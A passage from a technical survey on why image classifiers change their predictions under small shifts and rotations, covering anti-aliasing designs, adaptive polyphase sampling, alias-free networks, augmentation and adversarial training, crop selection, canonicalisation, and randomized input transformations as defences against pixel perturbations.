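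Their crop-shift test gave much lower rates. They cut a random square from each photograph, moved the square diagonally by one pixel and resized both versions to the network's input size. The label changed in 5% to 14% of cases. Two trained versions of ResNet-50 from different software packages had rates of 6% and 14%, so the architecture alone does not determine the rate.

The tests probably gave different results because their pictures resembled the training data to different degrees. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the embedded photographs to nearly the full frame, the rate fell from about 30% to about 10%. In the crop-shift test, it was close to zero for photographs that closely resembled training images and close to 30% for those that resembled them least. A network can therefore seem almost invariant on typical photographs but be much less so on others.

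The sensitivity also grows with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of successive layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. This fits the aliasing explanation, since deeper layers come after more subsampling.

Shifman and Weiss applied their stricter worst-case test to newer networks in 2024, using crop shifts. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose predicted label or retrieved nearest neighbour changed under the worst shift of up to one pixel or up to nine pixels.

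| Network | Label, 1 pixel | Neighbour, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 54 | 30 | 90 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 6 | 34 | 14 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP | 15 | 43 | 35 | 78 |
| DINOv2 | 7 | 38 | 16 | 73 |

The paper's main result is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images. This figure refers to changes in the retrieved neighbour. For DINOv2, the neighbour changes for 38% of images and the label for 7%. When the one-pixel shift is random, DINOv2's neighbour changes in 15% of cases and its label in 2%.

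Large training sets did not solve the problem. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion pairs of images and captions, changed its label more often than any other network in the table, though its label figures may not be fully comparable because its accuracy was measured with a different kind of classifier. DINOv2 did slightly worse in every column than ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. Encoders released since 2024 may behave differently.

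### Blurring before subsampling

The simplest way to avoid aliasing is not to subsample. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant when they shrank the test pictures and moved them inside a black frame, although it had never been trained on pictures of that size. Its accuracy, about 80%, was similar to that of the same kind of network with subsampling. However, the computation quickly becomes impractical for larger images. Without subsampling, a network that normally halves its resolution three times would have to compute its last layers at 64 times as many positions.

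The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, because blurring removes rapid alternations. Zhang's 2019 design does this inside the network by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and then keeping every second value.

In the earlier example, the maxima are 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. A mild blur gives each value a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each. With circular padding, the result is 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. The even positions hold 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the odd positions hold 0.75 throughout. Both sets average 0.75 because this blur cancels the alternating component exactly.

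If the rest of the network only computed weighted sums and averaged them at the end, this would be enough for invariance to circular shifts. Real networks also apply a nonlinearity after most layers, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the next layer subtracts 0.8 and applies ReLU, the even values become 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and the odd values all become 0, so the averages differ again.

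Azulay and Weiss construct a similar example, and Chaman and Dokmanić argue that even a perfect blur would not solve the problem. The samples taken before and after a shift would have the same sum but different individual values, so ReLU would set different parts of them to zero. Blurring therefore reduces the effect of a shift but does not guarantee that the output stays the same.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested blurring in ResNet-18, a small residual network, using random circular shifts. They trained the networks on unshifted pictures, so any improvement came from the design. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to three pixels, the strongest blur raised consistency from 90.9% to 98.2%. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 32 pixels, consistency rose from 80.4% to 87.9%. Accuracy on unshifted pictures also rose by about two percentage points on each dataset. Too much blurring would lower accuracy by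 removing useful detail.

The improvement is weaker on pictures unlike those used in training. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, the consistency of the network with blurring fell from 98.2% to 89.2%. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on small photographs in a black frame and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

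### Choosing the sampling grid by its norm

Chaman and Dokmanić remove the dependence on a fixed starting point. With a stride of 2, a layer can keep the values at either even or odd positions, and ordinary networks always keep the even ones. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps whichever set has the larger norm.

In the example, the values at even positions (0 1 0 1) have an L2 norm of $\sqrt{2}$ and those at odd positions (1 1 1 1) have a norm of 2, so APS keeps 1 1 1 1. After the one-step shift, the full sequence of maxima is 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0. The values at even positions are now 1 1 1 1 and those at odd positions are 1 0 1 0. APS again keeps 1 1 1 1 because the shift swaps the two sets without changing their norms.

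A layer with a stride of 2 can sample an image on four grids, because it can start from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. A stride of $s$ allows $s^2$ grids. APS chooses one grid for all channels of the feature map, based on their combined norm. It selects the same values before and after the shift, so ReLU also gives the same outputs for them. The values may appear in shifted positions, but the later layers are equivariant and global average pooling discards the positions at the end.

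This guarantees invariance to circular shifts by whole pixels, provided the network uses circular padding and no two competing grids have exactly the same norm. The guarantee does not depend on the learned weights, so it holds even before training. Chaman and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they combined APS with stronger blurring, ties between grids caused errors on two of the 50,000 ImageNet images with one blur and ten with another. On upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures, consistency remained at 100%, although accuracy was only about 45%.

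APS did not reduce the accuracy of convolutional networks on unaltered pictures. For ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 67.1% on ImageNet. However, invariance to shifts can make a network less robust to pixel perturbations.

### Alias-free convolutional networks

APS relies on the shift only rearranging the pixel values, but an object can also move by a fraction of a pixel, and the camera then records new values. With linear interpolation, a half-step shift turns the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. Taking the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5. The even and odd values now both average 0.75, so neither grid can reproduce the output APS returned before the shift, which averaged 1.

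The alias-free convolutional network (AFC), which Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry published in 2023, also handles shifts of a fraction of a pixel. It treats an image as samples of a smooth continuous signal and prevents every layer from creating frequencies that its samples cannot represent. Before subsampling, it removes all frequencies too high for the remaining samples to represent.

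Nonlinearities need a different treatment because they add high frequencies. AFC interpolates the feature map to a finer grid, applies the nonlinearity there, removes the frequencies that are too high for the original grid, and then returns to that grid. ReLU would still cause some aliasing, because its sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can fully represent. AFC therefore replaces the usual nonlinearity with a polynomial. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so a grid twice as fine can represent the result.

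The resulting guarantee covers circular shifts by any distance, including fractions of a pixel. For fractional shifts, it assumes idealised interpolation, which Michaeli and Soudry note can produce artefacts that do not occur in natural images.

It is unclear how much accuracy AFC loses compared with ConvNeXt-T, the ordinary network on which Shifman and Weiss say it is based. On their sample of 1,000 photographs, they measured 74.9% for AFC and 78.3% for ConvNeXt-T. They also list 82.1% for AFC on the full ImageNet validation set, a figure they copied from earlier work. The two tests are not directly comparable, so the 3.4-point difference in the sample may overstate the true loss.

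### The Alias-Free Vision Transformer

Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to the transformer XCiT. They replaced one large stride with several small ones and removed high frequencies before each. This preserves more detail than a single blur strong enough for a stride of 16. They also removed the positional encoding. This had little effect on accuracy, probably because XCiT's convolutional layers already relate neighbouring patches. In a separate test on the smallest model, removing only the encoding raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

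Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, was harder to adapt. Standard attention compares each token's query with every token's key to set how much each token contributes to the others. This works consistently when the image shifts by whole patches, but a one-pixel shift is only a sixteenth of a patch, and the nonlinear step that converts the comparisons into weights then gives different results.

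XCiT instead uses cross-covariance attention, which compares feature channels over the whole image. Leaving out a normalisation, it compares channel $i$ of the keys with channel $j$ of the queries by computing

$$\sum_n K_i(n)\,Q_j(n),$$

where $n$ runs over all positions. When the picture shifts, both channels move together, so each product moves to a new position but the sum stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this also holds for fractional shifts as long as the features have no excessive frequencies. The attention weights are therefore invariant, and the layer applies them to features that shift with the picture.

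Layer normalisation, which rescales each token by the spread of its own values, also breaks equivariance to fractional shifts. The alias-free version divides all tokens by one common value instead. The nonlinearities again run on a finer grid, but polynomial ones reduced accuracy significantly, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual smooth nonlinearity, which makes the network only approximately invariant.

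They compared it with the original XCiT and with a version that uses APS. The table gives their ImageNet results for the larger of two model sizes. Accuracy and consistency are percentages. Consistency is measured under random circular shifts, and robust accuracy is measured under the worst circular shift of up to six whole pixels in each direction.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Robust accuracy | Training time (hours) |
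|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
| APS | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

The alias-free version raises robust accuracy by more than ten points and lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. APS is as robust as the alias-free version to whole-pixel shifts but less consistent under half-pixel shifts, as its mechanism would suggest. APS also lowers accuracy by 0.7 points in the larger model and 2.0 points in the smaller one, whereas it raised accuracy in Chaman and Dokmanić's convolutional networks.

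The main drawback of the alias-free design is the amount of computation it requires. Training took about seven times as long as for the original, mostly because the network repeatedly converts its features to frequencies and back. Michaeli and Soudry suggest that current graphics processors are poorly optimised for these conversions. If so, training may become faster, but for now the slowdown is a serious obstacle to training large encoders this way.

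### Pooling helps with translation but not rotation

Fully connected layers are another source of sensitivity to shifts in some older convolutional networks, such as VGG-16. These layers come at the end of the network and give each position in the last feature map its own weights. When an object moves across the picture, the network therefore applies different weights to its features, even if the earlier layers respond to it in the same way.

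In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added global average pooling to VGG-16 at different depths. They tested the networks on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. To avoid black borders, they surrounded each picture with copies of itself, which makes a translation equivalent to a circular shift.

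Shifting the pictures lowered the original network's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a version with pooling at several depths and 6 points for a version with pooling only at the end. This last version also had a higher average accuracy over all shifts (66.4% compared with 64%), even though it had only about 82,000 trainable parameters, down from 5.2 million.

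Aliasing remained in these networks because they still subsample between layers. In a small experiment with MNIST digits, accuracy rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift. It peaked at multiples of the pooling size, as expected if the same values reach the later layers after those shifts.

The change did not help with rotations of up to 20 degrees or with changes of scale. Under rotation, the original network stayed above 62% accuracy, and the version with pooling at several depths did worst. Rotation changes how strongly a filter responds, while averaging over positions only discards where it responds. For example, a filter for vertical edges responds less to a tilted edge wherever that edge lies. For the same reason, the anti-aliased and alias-free designs are unlikely to prevent the failures that Engstrom and colleagues found under rotation.

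### From circular shifts to crop shifts

The exact guarantees of APS and AFC cover only circular shifts. Moving a 224 by 224 crop one pixel sideways produces the same image as a circular shift, except for one column at the edge, which shows a new part of the scene.

For a network that is exactly invariant to circular shifts, shifting the crop by one pixel is therefore equivalent to overwriting one column at the edge of the original image. Shifting it by nine pixels overwrites nine columns. One column contains 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.4%. However, the overwritten pixels can change by any amount, and invariance to circular shifts does not limit how the network responds to that change.

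Chaman and Dokmanić tested a form of crop shift on CIFAR-10 in which black pixels enter the frame instead of new parts of the scene. Networks with APS were perfectly consistent under circular shifts, but under these shifts they were consistent in 92.5% to 96.3% of cases, depending on the network and the blur. The ordinary networks reached 88.9% to 91.4%. These tests also used zero padding instead of circular padding, which may explain part of the drop in consistency.

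Shifman and Weiss tested AFC on crop shifts, which bring new parts of the scene into the picture. The worst one-pixel shift changed AFC's label for about 3% of photographs and its nearest neighbour for about 10%, although a one-pixel circular shift should change neither. DINOv2 did much worse, at 7% and 38%, so designing for circular shifts does help with crop shifts. With shifts of up to nine pixels, AFC's label changed for 12% of photographs and its nearest neighbour for 45%. ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 did only slightly worse on labels, at 14% and 16%. Shifman and Weiss therefore propose choosing a consistent crop before the picture enters the network.

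The Alias-Free ViT also had the highest robust accuracy on crop shifts of up to six pixels when Michaeli and Soudry compared it with the original XCiT, the APS version and three other transformers. This improvement is empirical, since the mathematics behind the design applies only to circular shifts.

Exact invariance to circular shifts may also be the wrong constraint for photographs. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, note that natural images are not circularly symmetric, since the left edge of a scene does not continue at the right edge. To test whether this affects accuracy, they restored the positional encoding in the smaller Alias-Free ViT. ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.4%, but it fell to 70.3% under random circular shifts.

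They then tried using the encoding only during training. Its strength fell gradually to zero over the first 320 of 400 passes through the data, so the finished network contained no encoding. This version reached 71.1% with and without circular shifts. It therefore kept more than half the gain without giving up invariance.

The network that keeps its encoding is more accurate, which Michaeli and colleagues take as evidence that circular symmetry does not match real photographs. The gain is small and comes from only two training runs per version. It may also arise because photographers tend to centre their subjects, so an object's position gives some information about its label. Azulay and Weiss had already suggested that guaranteeing invariance to shifts for every possible picture might lower accuracy on datasets with this bias.

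## Defending against shifts by training on them or choosing the crop

Network designs that guarantee invariance to circular shifts protect only partly against crop shifts and are unlikely to help against rotations. Other defences keep an ordinary network and change its training or its input. Training can include rotated and shifted pictures, or penalise the network when its predictions for two versions of a picture disagree. After training, the system can take a vote over the network's predictions for several versions of a picture, choose a crop that stays the same when the camera moves, or turn the picture upright before classifying it.

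### Random augmentation and the worst of ten

The simplest defence is data augmentation, which rotates and shifts every training picture at random. Engstrom and colleagues applied it within the same limits as the attack and compared it with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with a random search instead of PGD, which misses most of the transformations that fool the network. Training on the worst transformation in the full grid would take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training.

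The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly when the images were unaltered, randomly transformed or attacked with the grid of 775 transformations.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
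| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation provides most of the improvement in grid accuracy, and worst-of-10 training adds another ten points. On ImageNet, augmentation lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points and barely improves grid accuracy, while worst-of-10 training maintains ordinary accuracy and raises grid accuracy to 53%. On MNIST, augmentation alone is nearly enough, raising grid accuracy from 26% to 96%.

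Worst-of-10 training probably does better because the network already handles most random transformations. Ten draws are far more likely than one to include a transformation that fools it, so the network trains on its mistakes much more often.

This does not explain why augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by ten points. The range of transformations can't be the whole cause, since worst-of-10 training used the same range without lowering ordinary accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues give no explanation, and the drop may be specific to their training setup.

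Worst-of-10 training is slower than ordinary training because each step needs ten forward passes through the network instead of one, plus the same single backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues put the total training time at roughly six times the usual.

They also trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13% of the image size, a wider range than the attack uses. With worst-of-10 training, this raised grid accuracy from 69% to 71% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 53% to 50% on ImageNet.

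Networks augmented only with black filling depended on black borders. On CIFAR-10, alternating between black and mirrored filling during training largely removed this dependence, and grid accuracy was 57% with black filling and 53% with mirrored filling.

### Voting over transformed copies

Voting can be added without retraining the classifier. The system applies several random transformations to the input image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 15 degrees and shifts to 5% of the image size. Classification time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

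Voting helps when the network mislabels only a few of the copies near the adversary's picture, but it lowers accuracy when the network mislabels most of them. If the network mislabels 20% of the nearby copies, the wrong labels win a majority of nine votes only about 2% of the time. But if it mislabels 70% of them, the correct label wins a majority only about 10% of the time, whereas a single copy would be labeled correctly 30% of the time.

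This is probably what happened to the standard MNIST network, whose grid accuracy fell from 26% to 19% with voting. An adversary may already have rotated the digit by 30 degrees, and voting can rotate it by another 15, far beyond any angle the network saw in training. The other MNIST results fit this explanation, since voting slightly lowered grid accuracy for networks trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees and slightly raised it for those trained on rotations of up to 40.

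On the other datasets, voting raised grid accuracy for every network. The standard ImageNet network improved from 31% to 40%, though it lost almost three points on unaltered pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network gained only five points, to 8%, and lost twelve on unaltered pictures. Voting works best together with worst-of-10 training, where it raised grid accuracy from 71% to 82% on CIFAR-10 (with the wider training range) and from 53% to 56% on ImageNet. It also raised that CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.0% to 93.4%.

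### Penalising disagreement between copies

Augmentation asks the network to label each transformed picture correctly but never compares its predictions for two versions of the same picture. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty for disagreement. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. In its basic form, training minimises

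$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(T(x)),\, p_\theta(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ ranges over the allowed transformations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. For example, a network choosing between two classes might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an upright picture and 0.6 for a rotated one. Both labels are right, but the penalty is still about 0.31, so training pushes the two predictions together before the label changes.

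In practice, Yang and colleagues approximate the maximum with the worst of ten random transformations, or replace it with a single random one. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. Training on unaltered pictures while penalizing disagreement with one random copy reached 73.5% grid accuracy, compared with 58.3% for random augmentation alone. This beat worst-of-10 training without a penalty and took much less computation. These figures may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test images, but they found improvements over a wide range of values.

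Drawing 20 transformations instead of ten roughly tripled the training time for a small gain. A five-step gradient search did surprisingly well and produced the best main result on CIFAR-10, 78.9%, although gradient search is a poor attack on trained networks. Evidently, a training example does not have to be the worst one available to be useful.

The penalty also compares well with building rotation into the network. Yang and colleagues tested a network whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns. Its grid accuracy was only 17% after standard training and 72% after training with random rotations. Equivariance to exact quarter turns doesn't guarantee anything for the angles between them, so the network still has to learn those from examples.

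Yang and colleagues also prove that invariance need not reduce ordinary accuracy if the possible images divide into separate groups, each containing the versions of one picture, and every image in a group has the same label probabilities. If a classifier gives different outputs within a group, one of those outputs has the lowest expected loss. Because the label probabilities are the same throughout the group, returning that output for every image in it cannot raise the average loss.

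The argument works only if the groups don't overlap. L-infinity balls do overlap, so a chain of small steps can lead from one class to another. Rotations by up to 30 degrees would also chain together into a full turn, so the theorem defines each group by the versions that occur in the data. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function, conditions that real training doesn't meet. Relative to standard training, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that already vary in orientation, but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

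A recent version of the idea compares the evidence behind the predictions. Jiao and colleagues divide a picture into 16 regions and add them one at a time until the network can make a confident prediction. They then transform the picture and penalize the network for ranking the corresponding regions in a different order. The penalty applies only to pictures the network already labels correctly and confidently, so that training does not reinforce bad evidence.

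The gains are small. Averaged over four kinds of transformation, none chosen to fool the network, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.12 and 0.30. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse under cropping and rotation. For a vision transformer, the method increased the time for one pass through the training data from 2.6 to 5.4 hours.

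### Choosing the same crop before and after a shift

Training on shifts reduces errors but doesn't provide a guarantee. Shifman and Weiss's method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, needs no training and comes with a bound for crop shifts. It classifies a smaller crop of the picture, chosen so that a small camera movement rarely changes which crop is selected.

The method scores every crop of a fixed size and keeps only the local maxima, the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours. It discards maxima at the edge of the range because the score may still be rising there, in which case a small shift would reveal a higher-scoring crop just outside the old frame. It then passes the highest-scoring remaining crop to the network.

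The score must depend only on the pixels inside the crop, so that the same crop gets the same score wherever it lies in the frame. It does not have to find the object. Shifman and Weiss use two scores. One multiplies the crop by a fixed filter of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, with positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, which responds to large bright or dark areas.

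The bound follows from counting crops. Suppose the picture measures $n$ by $n$ pixels and the crop $k$ by $k$. The crop then has $m = n - k + 1$ possible positions in each direction. If the adversary can shift the picture by up to $\Delta$ pixels in each direction, all the shifted versions together contain $(m + 2\Delta)^2$ different crops, and $(m - 2\Delta)^2$ of these appear in every version. If the best crop overall is one of the shared ones, every version contains it and the method always selects it. Assuming that the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere, the probability that some shift changes the selected crop is at most

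$$1 - \left(\frac{n - k + 1 - 2\Delta}{n - k + 1 + 2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Shifman and Weiss use 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel pictures, so $m = 85$. For one-pixel shifts, the crop stays the same with a probability of at least $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound is $(67/103)^2$, or 42.3%. (The count leaves out the rule against crops at the edge. Including it would lower the one-pixel bound to about 90.8%.)

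This describes the average over many pictures and doesn't prove anything about a particular one. It also assumes that the score behaves like a random number, which is reasonable for the random filter but less so for the smooth Mexican hat.

The table compares DINOv2 with and without crop selection, using the random filter. All figures are percentages. The last four columns give the share of photographs whose label or nearest neighbour stayed the same under the worst crop shift.

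| Version | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Neighbour, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 84.1 | 93.5 | 62.4 | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| With crop selection | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 |
| Theoretical lower bound | – | 91.0 | 91.0 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

The measured figures exceed the bound partly because the network often gives the same output for two different crops. The gain is largest for the nearest neighbour. DINOv2 with crop selection is also more accurate than the alias-free convolutional network and more stable on all four measures.

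The accuracy lost depends on the network and the size of the crop. DINOv2 lost 1.4 points and OpenCLIP 1.6, but ConvNeXt-L lost 5.4. A smaller crop has more possible positions, which improves the bound, but it shows less of the scene. Shifman and Weiss suggest that choosing the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture should not reduce accuracy, but by their formula the bound for one-pixel shifts would then be only $(31/35)^2$, or 78%.

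The method becomes exactly invariant to circular shifts if crops may wrap around the edges. A picture and its shifted version then contain the same $n^2$ crops, so the method always selects the same one. With this version, DINOv2 kept 83.9% accuracy and was perfectly consistent, again without retraining.

Both versions handle only whole-pixel shifts. A real camera movement usually involves a fraction of a pixel and some noise, which would scramble the random filter's scores. The Mexican hat filter would probably be more reliable, since small changes in the pixels change its score only slightly.

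### Bringing the picture to a standard pose

Crop selection is an example of canonicalisation, which converts every version of an input to one standard version before classifying it. For rotation, the standard version would usually be the upright picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, define the choice with an energy function $E$, a score that is low for typical pictures:

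$$T^* = \arg\min_{T} E(T(x)).$$

The network then classifies $T^*(x)$. With quarter turns, a photograph and its rotated copy lead to the same four candidates, so the same picture has the lowest energy in both cases. This is the same argument as for circular crops, and it holds for any energy function. Invariance doesn't imply accuracy, because a bad energy function could consistently give the upside-down version the lowest energy.

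Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCal, computes its energy with two large networks trained on internet pictures. CLIP gives a lower energy when the picture clearly matches some category. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, gives a lower energy when it predicts the added noise well. For continuous transformations, FoCal uses the energies found so far to choose the next candidate, and typically needs 50 to 100 tries. Each try takes five to ten noise predictions, so one picture can require hundreds of runs of a large network.

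FoCal reportedly matches or outperforms an earlier canonicaliser trained for specific datasets, even on those datasets. It also improves recognition of objects seen from unusual 3D angles. The guarantee of invariance doesn't cover such changes of viewpoint, because nobody can recover an object's hidden side from a single picture.

A canonicaliser can also worsen results on pictures that were already upright. *CP²* (van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers, 2025) reports results for a network that outlines objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Quarter turns reduced its score for outline quality from 47.8 to 12.8 out of 100. With a small network that predicts the rotation so that the system can undo it, the score was 43.5 for both upright and rotated photographs. For upright photographs, this is more than four points lower than without the added network, presumably because the system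 sometimes turns them the wrong way.

Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, also predict the transformation with a small network that reuses the classifier's first layers. On rotated MNIST digits, accuracy rose from 53% to 96% without any change to the classifier, while accuracy on unrotated digits fell by about two points. A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained with augmentation, which reached 95.1% and 70.7% on rotated, scaled and sheared photographs of moths from two collections. The better of their two versions reached 96.5% and 72.8%, and a classifier trained without augmentation reached 90.2% and 61.7%, so augmentation gave most of the gain without canonicalisation.

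The choice of energy function and search method also matters. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty energy functions, which score how unlike the training data a picture is, and nine ways of searching for the transformation that minimises the score. Scores based on distance from the training data worked best overall, combined with a random search followed by local refinement. This fits the earlier finding that a search through rotations and translations gets stuck if it only follows the slope from one starting point.

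Arbitrary angles are harder to handle than quarter turns because rotating a picture by them blurs it and leaves empty corners. If an adversary rotates a picture by 20 degrees and a canonicaliser rotates it back, the result differs from the original. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026), a canonicaliser tested on rotations of up to 30 degrees was not perfectly invariant for this reason.

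Yang and colleagues measured how much this can matter under the grid attack. They trained one network to estimate the rotation and shift of a CIFAR-10 picture and another to classify the corrected picture. When they subtracted the estimate from the adversary's transformation and applied only the difference to the original picture, grid accuracy was 83%, which shows that the estimates were good. But a deployed system has no access to the original and must correct the transformed picture itself. When they did this, accuracy was only 45%, below the 58% that the same kind of classifier achieved with random augmentation and no correction. Training the classifier on pictures that have been transformed and then corrected might recover some of the loss.

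## Random image transformations as a defence against pixel perturbations

Shifts and changes of scale can fool a classifier, but they might also protect it against pixel perturbations. PGD computes a separate change for every pixel, so a perturbation may work only while each change stays in the right place. If a system randomly resizes, shifts or crops every picture before classifying it, the changes move out of place. The adversary can't know the transformation in advance, because the system chooses it only after receiving the picture. Defences based on this idea did well against attacks that ignored the randomness, but most failed against attacks that accounted for it.

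### Why moving a perturbation might disarm it

The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also shows when this defence should work. If 784 pixels each have a weight of size $m$, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $784\,\varepsilon m$. If the system then shifts the picture by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight instead. When neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the perturbation has no more effect than random changes, which typically move the sum by only about $28\,\varepsilon m$.

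If 90% of neighbouring weights have the same sign, however, the shifted perturbation still moves the sum by about $627\,\varepsilon m$, or 80% of the original effect. The defence therefore depends on the network responding very differently to the same pattern at neighbouring positions. A network trained on randomly shifted pictures has learned to respond similarly at those positions, at least to patterns that help it recognise objects.

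### Resizing, padding and cropping

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299 by 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining and hardly affects accuracy on unperturbed pictures. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all the tested networks had labelled correctly, accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

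They tested it against adversaries with different amounts of knowledge. One was unaware of the defence, another optimised the perturbation for a single size and position, and the most capable optimised it for 21 combinations of size and position at once. The table gives the percentage of images that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, labelled correctly with the defence in place. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack repeatedly refine a perturbation to make its L2 norm small.

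| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One combination | 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 10/255$ | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Without the defence, the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks reduced accuracy to zero. Shifting the picture by a single pixel was often enough to make them fail. In one test, Xie and colleagues enlarged the pictures to 330 pixels, which left only four positions in the frame. They optimised the perturbation for three of the positions and classified the picture at the fourth. Accuracy was 97% under DeepFool and 70% under Carlini-Wagner.

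Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence also came second in a public contest, according to the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Xie and colleagues give a score of 0.924 for the combination, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. The contest ran every defence on the same attacked pictures, so it did not test this one against an attack designed for it.

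In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) cut 30 random 90 by 90 crops from each 224 by 224 picture, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions. This restored the correct label for 40% to 60% of attacked ImageNet pictures, compared with the network's 76% accuracy on unaltered pictures. They also tried two ways of rebuilding the picture. Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a database of a million clean patches.

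Guo and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew the network but not the transformation. They argued that a strong defence should be random and hard to differentiate, meaning the adversary can't easily compute how the output depends on the pixels. The randomness would force the adversary to find one perturbation that works for all possible transformed pictures.

### Optimising the average loss

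An adversary can search for such a perturbation directly. The method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the defence draws its transformations:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, T(x + \delta), y)\big].$$

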